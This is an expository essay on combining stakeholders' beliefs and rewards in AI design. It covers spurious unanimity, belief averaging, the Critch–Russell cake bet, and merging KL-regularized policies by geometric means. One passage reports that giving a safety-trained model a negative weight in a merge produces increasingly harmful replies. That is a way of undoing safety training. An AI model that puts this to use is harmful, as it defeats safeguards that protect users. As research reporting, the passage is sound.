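*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) defines spurious unanimity as agreement on a choice without agreement on the reasons for it. Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a richer and faster-growing neighbor. Some of its people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough trade to end it. The rest want to keep it and expect only a little extra traffic. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organization is ready to build it as soon as they agree. Mongin holds that their agreement gives the organization no reason to build it.

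He argues that an outside observer needs reasons to rank one option above another, and a bare preference isn't a reason. The observer must therefore look at people's reasons for their preferences. When those reasons contradict each other, everyone's agreement on the conclusion doesn't help the observer choose between them. The observer may still decide that the bridge is a good idea, but only by siding with one of the groups.

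People commonly favor the same action even though they disagree about both the probabilities and the outcomes. Mongin uses Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which a rational person has a utility for each outcome and a personal probability for each event. Suppose two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. If events can be divided finely enough, there is an event that the first person thinks is more likely than not and the second thinks is less likely than not. An action will then appeal to both if it produces the first person's preferred outcome when the event happens and the second person's when it doesn't. Mongin shows that there are infinitely many such actions.

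Mongin also extends the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the destruction and the other only the comfort, but each thinks the good outweighs the bad. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too. The extension seems too strong, because it would also make ordinary compromises spurious. In the painkiller example, the first stakeholder may like C for its figure and the second for its advice to see a pharmacist, yet their shared preference for C over a coin toss is a good reason to choose C. Neither stakeholder has to be wrong about anything, whereas Ann and Bob can't both be right about the law.

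In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) consider only disagreements about facts. Their example is a duel between two gentlemen, each of whom values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. A man with these utilities will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both are at least 85% sure of winning, so both want to fight. The three conclude that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't conclude that it should be forbidden.

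### Why a group can't respect every agreement

Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. Hylland and the economist Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed what happens without that assumption. Suppose a group, like each of its members, maximizes expected utility with one belief and one utility function, and never overrides a unanimous preference. According to Brandl's summary of Mongin's result, the group's preferences must then match one member's, unless all the members share a belief or a utility function. The stricter Pareto premise, which makes every weight in Harsanyi's theorem positive, leads to a contradiction.

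Suppose the agent can take bets on the law that affect only Ann. Bob is indifferent to them, so if Ann has any weight, the agent has to accept the bets she would accept and reject the ones she would reject. She would accept a bet that wins 1 if the law passes and loses 3 if it fails, but not one that wins 1 and loses 5. To match her on every such bet, the agent has to believe that the law has an 80% chance of passing. To match Bob on bets that affect only him, it has to believe that the chance is 20%. It can't believe both, so either Ann or Bob must have a weight of zero.

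The agent could use Ann's belief to evaluate outcomes for Ann and Bob's belief to evaluate outcomes for Bob, which is the calculation that gave 11.2 for the contract. This respects every unanimous preference, but the agent would then have no single belief. It would act as if Ann mattered four times as much as Bob if the law passes and a quarter as much if it fails. Savage's axioms rule this out because they require an agent's ranking of outcomes to stay the same however the facts turn out.

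According to Mongin, most writers respond by giving up full respect for unanimity and keeping the group rational. He points out that this response requires an argument that groups should be rational, which is as open to doubt here as it was in Diamond's case. The objection to spurious unanimity doesn't require that argument.

### Unanimity without bets

Gilboa and colleagues keep the unanimity condition only for choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. If every member is indifferent between two such choices, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its belief is a weighted sum of their beliefs, with the belief weights adding up to 1.

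This condition constrains the group's beliefs even though it applies only where members' beliefs agree. Suppose every member gives some event a 50% chance. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The condition requires the group to be indifferent too, so the group must also give the event a 50% chance. The proof starts with events like this one and extends the result to all others. Like Pareto indifference in Harsanyi's theorem, the condition doesn't determine the size or sign of the weights. Brandl adds further axioms, including equal treatment of all members, and arrives at a plain average of beliefs and a sum of range-normalized utilities.

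With equal weights, Ann and Bob's agent gives the law a 50% chance and refuses the contract. In the duel, the averaged belief gives each man an even chance of winning, so each has an expected utility of −2 and the group prefers that they don't fight.

Restricting unanimity this much also excludes some harmless agreements. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) describe a computer scientist who needs $1 million for a start-up. She thinks it has a 90% chance of making $10 million. An investor thinks the chance is only 30%, but is willing to put up the money in return for half the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement about the odds, because both would still want it if they shared either one's belief.

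A change passes their test if there is some single belief under which everyone would want it. Nobody has to hold that belief, and the person applying the test doesn't have to know what anyone believes. The start-up passes and the duel fails. Ann and Bob's contract also fails, because Ann would want it only if the chance of the law passing were above 55%, and Bob only if it were below 45%. A trade of a banana for an apple passes automatically, because the people differ only in their tastes, which can't be mistaken.

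This test is useful to a developer because beliefs are hard to observe, but it only filters out bad arguments from unanimity. When people want different things, as they do over A and B, it gives no ranking, so the developer still needs some way to form a group belief.

### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

Averaging beliefs has a weakness of its own. Suppose an urn contains 90% black balls and 10% white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls in total (zero or two).

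Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%, because the other person probably drew black too. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%. If both say 10%, the average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number of black balls is certainly even. This is Mongin's example with numbers added.

Later writers call this problem complementary ignorance, because each person lacks information the other has. The restricted condition doesn't protect against it, since the two people agree on the probability. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) explains that the condition can require society to go against what everyone would prefer if they pooled what they knew. In the urn case, both people would refuse an even-money bet that the number is even, so society must refuse it too, although the bet is sure to win. The paper also notes that someone who knows enough about people's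 beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their private information.

The problem disappears in the urn case if the two people tell each other their answers. Each can then infer that the other drew white, and both change their answer to 100%. A developer should therefore let stakeholders see each other's evidence before recording what they want. Most preference surveys ask each person alone, so people may answer without knowing one another's evidence.

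*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) describes a similar problem in which people agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. One person thinks Brexit will harm the British economy because the government's advisers said so and can be trusted. Another thinks the advisers denied it and were mistaken. Both give harm a high probability and may therefore want Britain to stay in the European Union, but their agreement is no better founded than the agreement about the bridge.

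A developer could also ignore stakeholders' beliefs and combine only their utilities. Economists in what Mongin calls the ex post school do this. They respect unanimity about outcomes but not about uncertain prospects, and leave the observer to form a probability from all the relevant information. Mongin complains that this advice is vague, but it suits some questions about AI systems well. A health service that has tested its assistant on thousands of questions has no reason to average its patients' guesses about the error rate. It has less evidence when the dispute is about how widespread use of chatbots will change people's habits in ten years.

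### Agreement among people who are unsure

Many people don't have one exact probability for an event, but allowing for vaguer beliefs has mostly made the problem worse. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that if each person treats a range of probabilities as plausible, a group can respect every unanimous preference and give everyone some weight only if at least one probability is plausible to all of them. Ann and Bob meet this requirement if Ann considers anything from 40% to 60% plausible and Bob anything from 50% to 70%.

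*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) lets plausibility come in degrees. The group then has to ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone finds most plausible. If Ann's most plausible figure is 50% and Bob's is 51%, the impossibility returns, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible. Like the bets on the law, the result assumes that for each person, the choice between some pair of outcomes matters only to that person. Small differences in belief are therefore enough to break full respect for unanimity, though the result doesn't show that they do much harm under a rule such as averaging.

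People who are unsure may also decline to give an opinion. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers two politicians who both think that the chance of some event is between 20% and 80%. Under a proposed reform, the first gains 30 if the event happens and loses 70 if it doesn't, while the second loses 70 if it happens and gains 30 if it doesn't. Neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each can point to a plausible probability at which they would expect to gain from the reform (80% for the first and 20% for the second).

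If the group has to respect this shared refusal, it can't prefer the status quo, even though the reform leaves the two of them worse off by 40 in total whatever happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always respects such refusals must usually ignore some people's tastes, even when everyone has the same range of beliefs. They propose respecting a shared refusal only where people's tastes agree. The group must then keep a range of beliefs wide enough to include some weighted average of every combination of its members' beliefs.

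Choosing among policies by vote doesn't avoid the problem. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes two camps that disagree about an amendment, each of which believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Both camps support a two-thirds rule because both expect to win under it. Nakada and colleagues suggest judging a voting rule by a set of possible distributions of opinion instead. Under every distribution in the set, at least one voter should get the result they want more than half the time. If the set includes every possible distribution, the only rules that pass are weighted majority rules without ties.

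### The cake bet

Critch and Russell take the opposite approach and let the agent serve each person according to that person's own beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

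Before anyone sees the cake, the two can tell the robot to give all of it to Alice if it is red and all of it to Bob if it is green. Both prefer this bet to an even split, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet and only 20 from the split.

A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't favor Alice after seeing a red cake and Bob after seeing a green one. By the time the robot acts, it has seen the cake, and the color has no effect on how much anyone enjoys it. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if it is below 1/3, and they share if it is in between. At equal weights, for example, giving either of them the whole cake scores 15 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot splits the cake whatever its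 color.

To be Pareto-optimal by the owners' own beliefs, the robot has to change their weights as it learns. Critch and Russell prove that, at each step, it must multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner had assigned to the robot's observations so far. It then maximizes the weighted sum, using each owner's updated beliefs to predict what that owner will get. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. With the rescaled weights, giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob.

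This calculation follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The robot behaves as if it were unsure which owner's beliefs were correct and treated the starting weights as the odds. If the owners have the same beliefs, both weights are always multiplied by the same number, so their ratio never changes, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

Small differences in forecasting have large effects over a long period. Suppose Alice gives a 60% chance to each thing the robot later observes, and Bob gives it 50%. After ten observations, Alice counts about six times as much as Bob, and after fifty, about 9,100 times as much. The robot would then serve Alice almost exclusively, because Bob was slightly worse at prediction.

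Optimizing for each owner separately doesn't produce the bet. Alice's best policy gives her the cake whatever its color, and Bob's gives it to him. A coin toss between the two policies is worth 15 to each, which is less than either the split or the bet. The developer can find the bet only by optimizing for both owners together while keeping their beliefs separate.

### Should the robot take the bet?

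The bet gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 whatever the color, and the split gives them 40. No shared belief would make both of them prefer the bet, because Alice would need the chance of red to be above 2/3 and Bob would need it to be below 1/3. Their agreement on the bet is therefore spurious unanimity, with the same structure as Ann and Bob's contract.

The stakeholders in the painkiller example could make the same bet. Suppose the health service is waiting for a safety review of chatbots. The first stakeholder is 90% sure that the review will be favorable, and the second is 90% sure that it won't be. The assistant could give A after a favorable review and B after an unfavorable one. Each stakeholder expects 0.9 from this plan and only 0.8 from the compromise, C, so both would choose the plan. But whatever the review finds, one of them will get 1 and the other 0, for a total of 1 instead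 of the 1.6 they would get from C.

On Mongin's view, the agreement gives the robot no reason to carry out the bet. Alice agrees because she believes the cake will be red, and Bob because he believes it will be green, and the robot can't accept both beliefs. The loss of 10 arises because a second half-cake is worth less than the first. If the second half were worth as much, there would be no total loss, but still no belief that both could share would support the bet.

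Critch and Russell could reply that the owners already know they disagree. Their model assumes that each owner knows the other's beliefs and, having considered them, does not want to revise their own. Critch and Russell are also concerned with whether people will share a system at all. Two states that each expect a shared AI system to serve them poorly may race to build their own, leaving less time to make either system safe. A design that looks better to both states could prevent that, even if one of them is mistaken about the facts. Whether they race depends on their own expectations, and an impartial observer's view of the bargain would matter little to them.

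Consent is another possible answer. Two people who bet $100 on the year of Michael Jackson's birth can't both be right, but someone they chose to hold the money should still pay the winner. Mongin's argument is compatible with this. He distinguishes the claim that whatever everyone prefers is better from the democratic principle that a decision is legitimate because the people made it, and argues only against the first. Under this distinction, the robot can honor the bet because Alice and Bob agreed to it, without treating the bet as the best way to divide a cake.

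That defense requires actual consent. A developer who estimates users' beliefs and preferences from data and trains a system to exploit the differences between users is making bets for people who never agreed to them. Consent also doesn't cover third parties, such as children who would have eaten part of Bob's half. And consent may not last, because once the cake turns out to be red, Bob has nothing to gain from keeping the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the owners remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

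Bet-settling is therefore easier to defend when a few companies or governments, with their own lawyers and forecasts, negotiate a joint system than when the system is a public chatbot. Patients who were wrong about how often chatbots make mistakes would lose influence each time new test results came in, and many of them would have been wrong only because nobody gave them good information.

### Beliefs that stay consistent over time

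A developer who merges people's beliefs also has to choose when to merge them. The system can merge the beliefs and then update the result as evidence arrives, or let each person update first and then merge. With ordinary averages, the two orders can lead to different decisions.

Dietrich shows this with a variant of the duel. The first man wins if he is stronger, and the second wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The first man puts the chances of these three possibilities at 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second puts them at 15%, 15% and 70%. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, and the second, who doesn't mind dying, values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. The group's average utility is therefore 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second wins, and at first the group prefers not fighting.

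Then everybody learns that the second man doesn't have a better weapon.

| How the group forms its new belief | Chance that the first man wins | Group's expected utility from a duel |
|---|---|---|
| Average the old beliefs, then update | 83% | 0.08 |
| Update each man's beliefs, then average | 72% | −0.19 |
| Geometric average, in either order | 80% | 0.01 |

With ordinary averaging, the group now favors the duel in one order and opposes it in the other. A group that plans by one order and acts by the other won't stick to its plans. Someone could also exploit this inconsistency, for example by delaying the news until after a decision.

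A geometric average avoids this. For each possible state of the world, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results, as Shi and colleagues do with language models' probabilities for each token. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The answer is the same whether the group merges beliefs before or after learning new evidence, because evidence that rules out some states leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. The first man thinks he is 17 times as likely as his opponent to be the stronger one, and the second man thinks they are equally likely. The geometric average of 17 and 1 is about 4.1, both before and after the news. An ordinary average of the old beliefs depends partly on how much probability each man gave to the weapon, which no longer matters once both know there isn't one.

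Dietrich proves that this is essentially the only solution. Suppose the group maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, changes its preferences continuously as its members change theirs, and respects unanimous indifference whenever everyone has the same beliefs about everything. The group must then combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average. The proof requires at least three possible states of the world, unless there is no uncertainty. In that case, the result reduces to Harsanyi's theorem.

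The geometric average also solves the urn problem, at least when the group considers all four possible pairs of draws. The person who drew white first gives zero probability to any pair in which the first ball is black, and the other person does the same for the second ball. Multiplying their probabilities leaves only the pair with two white balls. But anyone with some weight in the average can also veto a possibility by giving it zero probability, whether because of good evidence or stubbornness. Dietrich assumes that nobody has ruled out at least one of the states.

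Another drawback of geometric averaging is that the group's probability can differ from one that all its members share. Suppose two people both think a law has a 50% chance of passing and differ only about how it might fail. One gives a 45% chance to a veto and 5% to a lost vote, and the other gives the reverse. The geometric average is 15% for a veto and 15% for a lost vote, so after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%, the group gives the law a 62.5% chance of passing. It would accept some bets that both members reject. Ordinary averaging keeps the group at 50%, however finely the developer divides the ways to fail. Dietrich suspects that no reasonable rule can both update consistently and satisfy the condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler.

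Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, doubts that the order of merging and updating beliefs should be irrelevant. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance to no disease outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while another is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. The first expert is now certain that it is mild, and the second is still certain that it is severe. Averaging these updated beliefs gives each possibility a 50% chance. But the first expert had thought an outbreak unlikely, which is a reason to trust that expert less. Averaging the original beliefs and then updating takes this into account, and gives a mild outbreak only a 9% chance.

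Yang also proves that the group must always adopt the same expert's belief if the order never matters and the group always respects its experts' unanimous judgments and becomes more optimistic when all of them do. The same kind of reasoning leads back to ordinary averaging if the order has to be irrelevant only when the experts agreed beforehand on how likely the news was.

A system can therefore use ordinary averaging and remain consistent if it merges the stakeholders' beliefs once, before launch, and then updates the result by Bayes' rule. The problem in the duel arises only if the developer later averages the stakeholders' updated beliefs.

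Updating an average also moves weight toward better forecasters, using the same formula as the cake robot. The first expert gave the outbreak a tenth of the probability that the second did, so the first ends up with a tenth of the second's weight. But this changes only how much the system relies on each person's forecasts, whereas the robot also changes whose interests it serves. A developer can make the first change without the second. If tests show that the health assistant gets 97% of doses right, the group that expected 60% should have less influence on the system's estimate of its own errors, but its members' health should count as much as before.

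## When the order makes no difference

Merging behaviors afterwards failed in the three-option example because each stakeholder's policy only ever gave one reply, so neither policy showed that C was a good second best. Developers of language models usually reward a model for good replies but also penalize it for moving away from the model they started with. Policies trained this way keep the information about C, and a developer who combines them in the right way gets exactly the policy that merging the rewards first would have produced.

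### Training with a penalty

Reward models are imperfect, so a language model trained only to maximize reward tends to find replies that score well without being good. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, rewarded a summarizer only for the length of its summaries. Such a model could get full reward by copying the original text and cutting it off at the right point. The starting model, or reference policy, usually writes fluent text already, and a penalty for departing from it limits this problem. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) adds that the penalty helps the model keep its general language abilities.

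The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's probability, then average over the replies the policy gives. The result is zero if the two policies are the same. KL-regularized fine-tuning maximizes

expected reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't help. This requires the quantity

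reward − β × log(policy probability / reference probability)

to be the same for every reply. Solving for the policy gives

policy probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) derives the formula this way and notes that the best policy is unique. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

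Suppose the health assistant's reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and β is 0.2. For the first stakeholder, exp(reward / β) is 148.4 for A, 1 for B and 54.6 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.727, 0.005 and 0.268. The second stakeholder's policy swaps the probabilities of A and B, giving 0.005, 0.727 and 0.268.

These policies reveal much more than each stakeholder's favorite reply. The first policy is 2.72 times as likely to give A as C. The natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, and multiplying it by β gives 0.2, the gap between the first stakeholder's rewards for A and C. Anyone who has the policy, the reference policy and β can recover all the rewards this way, except for a constant added to the reward of every reply. Shi and colleagues found that this can be misused. They combined a model trained for better answers with one trained for safer answers,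 but gave the second a negative weight. The more negative the weight, the more harmful the replies became, although nobody had trained an unsafe model.

### Why the two orders agree

Let the stakeholders' weights be w₁ and w₂, adding up to 1. If the developer merges the rewards first, the probability of each reply is proportional to

reference × exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / β)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the reference probability equals itself to the power w₁ times itself to the power w₂. The expression is therefore the same as

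[reference × exp(r₁ / β)]^w₁ × [reference × exp(r₂ / β)]^w₂

Each bracket is one stakeholder's separately trained policy, apart from its Z. Since Z is the same for every reply, it drops out when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The best policy for the weighted sum of rewards is therefore the rescaled weighted geometric mean of the separate policies. The same argument works for any number of stakeholders.

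In the example with equal weights, the geometric mean of 0.727 and 0.005 is 0.060 for both A and B, and the geometric mean for C is 0.268. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.154, 0.154 and 0.691. Training on the averaged rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 gives the same three numbers.

| | A | B | C | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
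| First stakeholder's policy | 0.727 | 0.005 | 0.268 | 0.942 | 0.219 |
| Second stakeholder's policy | 0.005 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.219 | 0.942 |
| Plain average | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.268 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Geometric mean | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

A system produces the plain average if it tosses a coin for each reply to decide which policy to use. The plain average is worth 0.580 to each stakeholder, compared with 0.707 for the geometric mean. The reference policy is also worth more than 0.580 to each of them, so the developer would have paid for two rounds of training that left both stakeholders worse off.

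The plain average discards some information in the two policies that the geometric mean uses. Under the first policy, A is only 2.7 times as likely as C, while under the second, C is 55 times as likely as A. The geometric mean multiplies the two policies' odds of C over A and takes the square root, which makes C about 4.5 times as likely as A. The plain average gives C the average of its two probabilities, 0.268, so it can never make a reply more likely than it is under the policy that favors it most.

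The separate policies also reflect how much each stakeholder cares about different questions. In the earlier example of painkillers and infant doses, trading the two questions gave each stakeholder 3 instead of 2. With β at 0.5 and an even-handed reference policy, the geometric mean of the policies gives each stakeholder 2.76, which is most of the gain from the trade, while the plain average gives 2.12.

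### When the plain average does better

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes both averages as ways of staying close to all the policies at once. They differ because KL divergence depends on which policy comes first. The geometric mean minimizes the weighted divergence from the merged policy to the separate ones, and the plain average minimizes it in the other direction. The geometric mean therefore favors consensus and excludes any reply to which even one policy gives zero probability. The plain average favors coverage and keeps every reply that any policy might give.

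Stakeholders don't always want consensus. If C is the vague reply worth 0.4 to each of them, the geometric mean gives it 23% of the time and is worth 0.477 on average to each stakeholder. The plain average gives it only 5% of the time and is worth 0.495. This is consistent with the two orders being equal, because the geometric mean maximizes reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the plain average departs further. But a developer who sees the penalty only as a safeguard during training might reasonably prefer the plain average in this case.

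### As the penalty shrinks

When β is close to zero, each policy gives its favorite almost every time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that a policy trained for one set of weights then does badly under any other set with a different best reply. One might expect merging to get worse too. The plain average does, but the geometric mean improves:

| β | C in each separate policy | C in the geometric mean | Value of the geometric mean | Value of the plain average |
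|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| 0.2 | 0.268 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.580 |
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.909 | 0.773 | 0.536 |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.995 | 0.799 | 0.505 |

The geometric mean selects C for any β above zero. At β = 0, every product is zero, so it can no longer single out C.

In practice the method would fail well before β reaches zero, because it depends on probabilities that training barely affects. At β = 0.05, the first stakeholder's policy should give B about twice in a billion replies. A model that learns from its own sampled replies will almost never sample B, so nothing in training ensures that the probability is two in a billion rather than two in a million, and the geometric mean is sensitive to that difference.

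### Conditions for the equality

The proof assumes that training finds the best possible policy, but real training stops early and works with a limited model. Shi and colleagues prove that if no reply's log-probability is off by more than some amount in any of the policies, the merged policy falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of that amount. The multiple grows as the policies move away from the reference policy. The condition must hold for every reply, though, including those too rare to appear in training.

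The policies must also be trained with the same β. Suppose the developer trains the first stakeholder's policy with a β of 0.1 and the second's with a β of 0.2, then takes an ordinary geometric mean of the two. The result is the policy that training would produce if the first stakeholder had twice the second's weight, and it is worth 0.835 to the first and 0.594 to the second. A developer who knows both βs can correct the exponents, but someone who downloads two finished models may not know them.

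Some popular training methods break this condition in a less visible way. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) compared geometric means of models trained on many different rewards with models trained directly on the combined rewards. Two of the training recipes discarded the scale of the reward, so every model moved about equally far from the reference policy. When several models moved in different directions, their changes partly canceled out, and the geometric mean stayed too close to the reference policy. The researchers had to amplify the mean's shift from that policy to match direct training.

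If the policies start from different reference models, the geometric mean is still the best policy for some objective, but the penalty in that objective measures distance from a geometric mean of the reference models. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution for a penalty of this kind. If the developer uses no penalty, the equality fails. This matters more now that some researchers who train models to reason argue for dropping the penalty so that the model can explore more freely.

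Weights that don't add up to 1 are easier to handle. Liu and colleagues show that the reference policy's exponent is then 1 minus the sum of the weights. If two stakeholders each have a weight of 1, for example, the exponent is -1, so the developer multiplies their policies and divides by the reference policy once. Without that division, the reference policy would count twice.

With a single stakeholder, the same formula lets a developer change β after training. Raising the policy to a power λ and the reference policy to the power 1 − λ gives the policy that training with β/λ would have produced. With λ at 2, the first stakeholder's policy becomes 0.881 for A, 0.119 for C and almost nothing for B, as if β had been 0.1 from the start. Liu and colleagues tried this on models that summarize Reddit posts. The adjusted models performed about as well as retrained ones, and the results correctly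 indicated that the original penalty had been too strong. Very high values of λ made a chatbot's text incoherent.

### Other penalties

Shi and colleagues extend this result from KL divergence to a large family of penalties, each of which applies a curved function f to the ratio of policy probability to reference probability. The developer transforms each stakeholder's ratio using the slope of f, takes the weighted average, and reverses the transformation. For the usual KL penalty, the transformation is a logarithm, which gives the geometric mean. For KL divergence in the other direction, it is a reciprocal, so the developer averages the reciprocals and adjusts the result to make the probabilities add up to 1.

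The method works if the slope of f becomes infinite as a reply's probability approaches zero. Every reply with a finite reward then keeps some probability, so the rewards remain recoverable. Two well-known penalties, total variation and chi-squared, do not meet this condition.

With a chi-squared penalty and β at 0.2, the first stakeholder's best policy gives A 58% of the time, C 42% of the time, and B never. The policy would be the same whether B were worth 0.3 or −50 to the first stakeholder. This is a milder version of the problem with unpenalized training.

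### One token at a time

The equality applies to complete replies. To use it exactly, a developer would have to rescale the probabilities of every reply the models could write, which isn't feasible. Systems instead apply the formula to each token as they write it. Liu and colleagues show that this amounts to taking a weighted average of the models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token.

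The shortcut can change the result. Suppose A and C both begin with "You can", while B begins with "Please ask". The first policy chooses "You can" with probability 0.995, and the second chooses it with probability 0.273. After rescaling, the geometric mean gives this opening a probability of 0.897. The system then chooses between A and C by the same method.

| | A | B | C | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder |
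|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole replies | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Token by token | 0.164 | 0.103 | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.690 |

The first stakeholder now does better than the second only because two of the replies happen to start with the same words. The exact formula reduces the score of "You can" by 37% because the two policies assign different probabilities to what comes next. The token-by-token method rescales the probabilities after the opening and so removes this reduction.

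Chan and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to demonstrate the problem. They multiplied its probabilities for continuing "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find physicists who were also authors. Working token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy", which starts with a word that suits both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then compared both methods with a single prompt for someone who was both a physicist and an author. The scores for whole strings correlated with that prompt's probabilities at 0.958, and the token-by-token scores at 0.090.

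The system reduces the error by writing several partial replies in parallel. At intervals, it drops those to which the combined models assign low probability and copies the more promising ones. The output approaches the exact result as the number of partial replies grows, but each additional one requires more computation.

The same difficulty arises for any agent that acts in steps. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained robots with a bonus for randomness, which plays the role of the penalty. They then averaged the scores that two policies gave each action, which is equivalent to taking a geometric mean at every step. The average is too high, because each score is calculated as if its own policy will make all the later decisions. They prove that the resulting loss is small if the two policies would behave similarly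 in the situations the robot reaches. The proof gives no useful bound for two deterministic policies that differ, because the distance between them is infinite by its measure.

The approximation can still be useful. Haarnoja and colleagues combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle, and the robot arm succeeded in all ten attempts, compared with three for the stacking policy alone. Working with language models, Hamidieh and colleagues adjusted for the canceled changes and then came about as close to the reward from direct training as a second training run did.

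### What the developer still has to decide

When the conditions hold, a developer can choose the order on practical grounds, by comparing the compute needed to retrain when the stakeholders' weights change with the compute needed to run several models for each reply. The moral questions are the same in either order, because the exponents in the geometric mean are the weights in the sum, and someone still has to decide how much each stakeholder counts.

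The geometric mean also depends on the reward scales. If the first stakeholder's rewards are 5, 0 and 4 instead of 1, 0 and 0.8, the merged policy gives A 62% of the time and C 38%, and almost never gives B. The plain average is less sensitive because the first stakeholder's rewards, however large, affect only half the replies, and the second stakeholder's policy still produces the other half. A developer who expects people to exaggerate may want the plain average despite its waste.

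Mistakes in the weights or scales also matter more when the penalty is weak. Halpern and colleagues point out that optimization can then turn a small gap in merged reward into a large shift in behavior. If the reference policy finds two replies equally likely, a gap of 0.05 makes the higher-reward reply about 1.3 times as likely as the other when β is 0.2, and about 150 times as likely when β is 0.01.

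The equality also holds only for weighted sums. A developer who thinks a sum treats people unfairly might want to maximize the product of the stakeholders' expected gains, or the lower of their two expected rewards. Both rules need a zero point for each stakeholder. The developer can't infer these points from the trained policies, so would have to ask the stakeholders.

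## Merging language models trained for different objectives

A system that takes the geometric mean of several policies has to run every stakeholder's model for every token, so with ten stakeholders, each reply takes about ten times as much computation. Developers can avoid this by averaging the models' parameters into one new model, which takes no more computation to run than any of the originals. Nothing guarantees that the new model will behave like the geometric mean, or even that it will work, so support for this method comes mostly from experiments.

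### Averaging parameters

Researchers call the method weight interpolation because a network's parameters are also called weights. If two models have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the merged model has parameters λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where λ is the first model's share.

Suppose the health assistant computes a score for each reply and turns the scores into probabilities. With a penalty strength β of 0.2, the first stakeholder's model scores A, B and C at 5, 0 and 4, and the second stakeholder's model scores them at 0, 5 and 4. If the scores depend linearly on the parameters, averaging the parameters also averages the scores, giving 2.5, 2.5 and 4. The merged model gives C 69% of the time, exactly as the geometric mean does.

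Real networks aren't linear in this way, because each layer multiplies the previous layer's results by its own parameters. Suppose each score is the product of two equal parameters in different layers. The first model stores its 5 for A as √5 × √5, and the second stores its 0 as 0 × 0. Averaging halves both of the first model's parameters for A, so A's score drops to 1.25 instead of 2.5. C's score stays at 4 because both models store it the same way. The merged model now gives C 89% of the time.

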